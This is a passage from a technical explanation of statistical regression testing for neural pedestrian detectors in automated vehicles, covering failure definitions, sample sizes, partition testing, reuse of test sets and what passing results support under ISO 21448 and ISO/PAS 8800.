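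A tester can also combine the rules, using a written attribute rule to define the class and a fixed list of inputs that satisfy it to compare model versions. When the list is no longer useful, the tester can use the rule to draw a new one.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Standard performance scores don't always reflect how dangerous an error is. Detectors mark each pedestrian with a box, and testers often score the box by its overlap with the labelled one (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together). *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows that the safer box can have the lower score. A box that leaves out part of a person may score above 0.5, while a box that is much too big may score below it. If a car's planning software steers close to the edge of each box, the small box could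 lead to a collision, but the big one would only make the car keep further away.

They therefore count a detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the entire labelled box. A different planner might need a different definition. The tester should choose the definition before the first run, because changing it later would make the old and new error rates impossible to compare.

The permitted error rate should follow from the risk people are willing to accept. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for hazards that can arise in a vehicle even when nothing in it is broken, defines an acceptance criterion as one that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. One of its examples uses traffic statistics to derive a limit of one accident in a given number of kilometres.

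To work back from accidents to a threshold for a single class, the safety team also has to estimate how often the car meets partly hidden people at night, how often a miss would lead to a collision, and how badly the collision would injure someone. These estimates may be rough, but making them before the test prevents the team from choosing whatever threshold its model happens to meet.

### How many inputs a class needs

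If a model fails on a share $\theta$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent tests reveal at least one failure is

$$1-(1-\theta)^n .$$

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) used this formula in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* to compare ways of testing ordinary software. Ten pedestrians drawn from the whole dataset, where the error rate is 5%, have a 40% chance of revealing a failure. Ten from the night group, where the error rate is 30%, have a 97% chance. A small sample from a failure slice is therefore enough to show that the weakness is still there.

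Showing that it has gone takes many more tests. If a model passes all $n$ tests, the upper limit on its error rate at a confidence level of $1-\alpha$ is

$$1-\alpha^{1/n} ,$$

a result that Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, use in their review of software testing. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. Ten passes support only an error rate below 26%. It takes 59 passes without a failure to support a rate below 5%, and 299 to support a rate below 1%. If people partly hidden at night make up 3% of pedestrians, a tester would have to look through about 10,000 pedestrians to find 299 of them.

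A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 2%, well below 5%, will pass 59 tests in a row only 30% of the time. The tester can allow a few failures by using a larger sample. Each row of the table supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a model with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
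| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Fifty-nine frames of the same person walking behind the same parked car are much closer to one test than to 59, so counting people or scenes is safer than counting frames.

Every version would fail an absolute limit of 5% on a weakness that developers haven't yet repaired. The tester can instead require that a new version does no worse than the last one. On a fixed list, this comparison should use only the inputs on which the two versions differ. Suppose the old version misses 90 of the 300 people and the new one misses 100. If the new version missed 15 people the old one found and found five the old one missed, a split at least that bad would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If it missed 60 the old one found and found 50 the old one missed, that figure would be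 about 20%. The error rates are the same in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that the model has become worse.

A decline is easy to miss in a small class. If a class has 20 members and the tester allows two failures, a model whose error rate has risen from 5% to 15% still passes 40% of the time. The tester should therefore decide how large a decline would matter and check that the class is big enough to detect it.

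### When classes beat random tests

It isn't obvious that dividing the inputs into classes helps at all. Suppose class $i$ has a failure rate of $\theta_i$ and receives $n_i$ tests. The probability of finding at least one failure is then

$$1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i} .$$

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compared such tests with random ones mathematically. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, classes help if at least one of them has a high density of failures. If none does, and the tester rarely samples the classes that contain failures, the tests can be many times less effective than random ones. The table applies the formula to ten tests of the invented detector.

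| Where the ten tests come from | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| All pedestrians, at random | 40% |
| People partly hidden at night | 97% |
| Five from the night group, five from everyone else | 86% |
| Everyone else | 35% |

If the tester had divided the pedestrians by something unrelated to the errors, every class would have a failure rate of 5%, and the chance would be 40% however the tester shared out the tests.

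Weyuker and Jeng also found that testing by class is never worse than random testing when all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Later work that Chen and colleagues review extended this to classes of different sizes, as long as each receives tests in proportion to its size. If the classes don't overlap, only proportional allocation is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing wherever the failures lie.

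The guarantee makes little difference for the detector. With 33 tests, a proportional allocation gives one to the night group and raises the chance of finding a failure from 81.6% to 82.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend the method for testers who have no information about where the failures are, but a tester with a confirmed failure slice has some and can reasonably test that slice far more heavily.

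Simulations by Hamlet and Taylor support this. They first used the setup of an earlier study, in which most of the 25 classes had few failures and a small share consisted almost entirely of failures. Running one test per class found a failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the same number of random tests. Making the classes more uniform hardly changed the difference. The advantage grew when they made the failure-prone classes rarer in ordinary use, because random tests then seldom reached them. They concluded that a few classes with very high failure rates are more useful than many nearly uniform classes with ordinary ones.

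Equivalence partitioning depends on uniform classes, and the night group is not uniform, since the model still gets 70% of it right. By Hamlet and Taylor's reasoning, it is a good class anyway. They also proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates tests on code written by the least experienced programmer or code with a history of failure. A neural network has no separate routines to suspect, but slice discovery can identify groups of inputs to suspect instead.

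Hamlet and Taylor also warn against designing classes around faults the tester has already found, which they compare to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. A slice found in the search data has this problem until the tester confirms its description on new inputs.

### Recovering the overall error rate

A test set with many members from failure slices gives a misleading overall result. If half of 600 test pedestrians are partly hidden at night, the detector will miss about 17% of them, although its error rate on all pedestrians is 5%. To correct for this, the tester can weight each class by its frequency in use, $p_i$:

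$$\hat\theta=\sum_i p_i\,\hat\theta_i .$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the observed error rate in class $i$. For the detector, this gives $0.03\times0.30+0.97\times0.042$, or 5%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\frac{\hat\theta_i(1-\hat\theta_i)}{n_i}} ,$$

which comes to about 1.1 percentage points with 300 people in each class. A random sample of 600 pedestrians would have a standard error of 0.9 points. Testing the night group heavily therefore costs a little precision in the overall rate, since half of the tests go to a class with a weight of only 3%.

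The formula requires classes that don't overlap. If the tester also has a class of people with umbrellas, some people will belong to both. Hamlet and Taylor suggest treating the overlap as its own class, so the weights would cover people in both groups, people in only one of them, and everyone else.

The weights should match how often each slice occurs on the streets where the car will drive. In a city where 10% of pedestrians are partly hidden at night, the same detector would miss 6.8% of all pedestrians. Chen and colleagues point out that developers often don't know these frequencies for a new product, and that they can differ between users and change over time. The tester can calculate the overall rate for several plausible mixes to see how much it varies.

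Frequency also doesn't measure harm. Abrecht and colleagues argue that rare but severe events can matter as much for safety as common ones. A repair that halved the night group's error rate would lower the overall rate by less than half a percentage point, so each class still needs its own result and pass criterion.

### Using the same test repeatedly

A test class becomes less useful as developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a team trains ten versions of the detector, all with a true error rate of 30% on the night group, and releases the one that does best on a class of 100 people. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will miss about 23 people on average, so the team will think it has gained seven percentage points. Its error rate on new people from the same group will still be 30%. With a class of 1,000 people, the false gain would be only about two points. Real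 versions tend to share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

Repeated attempts also weaken a pass criterion. A model with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests without a failure. If the team keeps changing the model slightly and retesting it, the chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 39%. A Bonferroni correction for ten attempts would raise the number of tests required from 59 to 104.

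The damage is greater if developers add the test inputs to the training data. For example, the Waterbirds model that recognised only 60% of new waterbirds on land would have scored 100% on the 56 in its training data.

Keeping two lists drawn with the same membership rule avoids most of these problems. Developers can inspect the first list freely and use it to look for causes of failure. Someone outside the development team keeps the second list, tests the model on it only for release decisions, and records each use. After the second list has been used for many decisions, that person draws a new one from fresh data. Running the current model on both the old and new lists shows whether the new one is harder, so that a harder list isn't mistaken for a decline in the model.

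### Repairs that make another group worse

Repairing one failure can make another worse. If a model relies on two incidental features, retraining that makes one less useful may lead the model to rely more on the other. Extra training on one group can also reduce the influence of the rest of the data.

The overall error rate may not reveal the damage. In this invented example, developers retrain the detector with more night images:

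| Group | Pedestrians | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden at night | 300 | 90 (30%) | 36 (12%) |
| With umbrellas in daylight | 400 | 20 (5%) | 60 (15%) |
| Everyone else | 9,300 | 390 (4.2%) | 390 (4.2%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 486 (4.9%) |

The overall rate improves slightly and the night class improves a lot, but the error rate for people with umbrellas triples. Just Train Twice had a similar trade-off on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell as the weakest group improved.

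After every repair, the tester should run all the regression classes and a random sample of other inputs. It also makes sense to search again for slices, because the repair may cause failures on inputs that no class covers, such as those with umbrellas if umbrellas have never caused trouble before. The search can compare the two versions and look for groups on which the old version succeeded and the new one fails, since the repair may have caused these failures.

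Testing many classes produces false alarms. If each of 50 classes has a 5% chance of failing even when the model hasn't become worse, there is a 92% chance that at least one will fail (assuming independent results). The team can retest a failed class on a larger sample of new members. But it should decide in advance that the second result is final, because repeating the test until the model passes could hide a real regression.

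### Retiring a class

Hamlet and Taylor argue that tests aimed at a particular fault lose their meaning once programmers have fixed it. The class no longer has a high failure rate, so it is no better than any other at finding new failures. If the detector's error rate on the night group fell to 5%, ten tests from that group would find at least one failure 40% of the time, the same as ten tests on randomly chosen pedestrians at the original overall error rate.

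This argument is weaker for neural networks. A programmer who corrects a line of code can expect it to stay correct until somebody edits it, but retraining can undo a repair without anyone noticing. The class is therefore worth keeping after the weakness has gone, perhaps with a smaller sample for routine checks and the full sample before each release.

Better reasons to retire a class are that its labels are wrong or that a broader class already covers it. Another is that the car gets a new camera whose images look different, in which case the tester should use the membership rule to collect new members. Abrecht and colleagues note that even an ageing sensor can change the data a network receives.

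A team shouldn't retire a class because the model keeps failing it, unless the system will no longer operate in the conditions the class covers. ISO 21448 lists functional restrictions among the ways to make a system safer. For example, a manufacturer could disable automated driving on unlit streets. It could then remove the unlit-street inputs from the night class, but it would need a new test of whether the car reliably recognises an unlit street.

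### What a pass supports under the safety standards

Two standards for road vehicles help define what a regression class can show about safety. ISO 21448 covers the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios in separate chapters. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that a manufacturer has to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones.

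ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of vehicle AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. Its table of contents includes component testing, safety analysis based on test results, and the retraining and revalidation of a system in use. Discovered slices would fit into the safety analysis, and regression classes into the revalidation. The document may change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

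Regression classes provide evidence about known scenarios. If the detector misses at most eight of 300 people in the night class, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate on that group is below 5%. The team can then claim that this weakness has not returned to an unacceptable level, provided that the 300 people are typical of those the car will meet.

That condition can be hard to justify. Cheng and colleagues examined an argument of this kind with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In their example, making a detector's boxes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high was enough to cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data. They wanted to conclude that the enlarged boxes would also cover every pedestrian in the operational design domain.

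To reach that conclusion, they had to assume that whatever holds for the detector on the training data also holds throughout the domain, which they call an extremely strong condition. They also had to add a claim that each labelled box surrounds the pedestrian. Using a regression class requires similar assumptions that the labels are right, the members fit the description, and the sample represents the group in actual use. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, so a safety argument needs separate evidence for each assumption.

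Even a perfect result on every regression class does not limit the error rate on other inputs. Suppose the classes together cover 8% of pedestrians, and the error rate in each is below 5%. They contribute less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, but the rate among the other 92% of pedestrians could be anything. A random sample may not reveal a failure in a small group. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of pedestrians, a random sample needs 598 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of 1,000 would include about five, and if the detector missed half of them, those two or three misses would look like ordinary errors.

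Random tests that reflect ordinary use can put an upper bound on the overall error rate even if no one knows which groups are weak. But Hamlet and Taylor calculated that it takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One passing test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Hamlet and Taylor thought that passing regression tests was a particularly weak reason for confidence, partly because classes that are good for finding faults don't represent ordinary use.

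Both kinds of test will miss some weaknesses. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, note that a network's weaknesses appear only on data that triggers them. They also distinguish a network's errors from failures of the vehicle, since another sensor may detect a person the camera missed. A regression class that tests only the camera's network therefore can't show whether the car would stop.

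The world can also change after testing. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older datasets. A detector trained on such data would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, and the car might then predict that they will move at walking speed. For this reason, ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use and look for new risks. If monitoring shows that a detector often misclassifies scooter riders, the team can collect more examples, measure the error rate on new ones and add a regression class for them.
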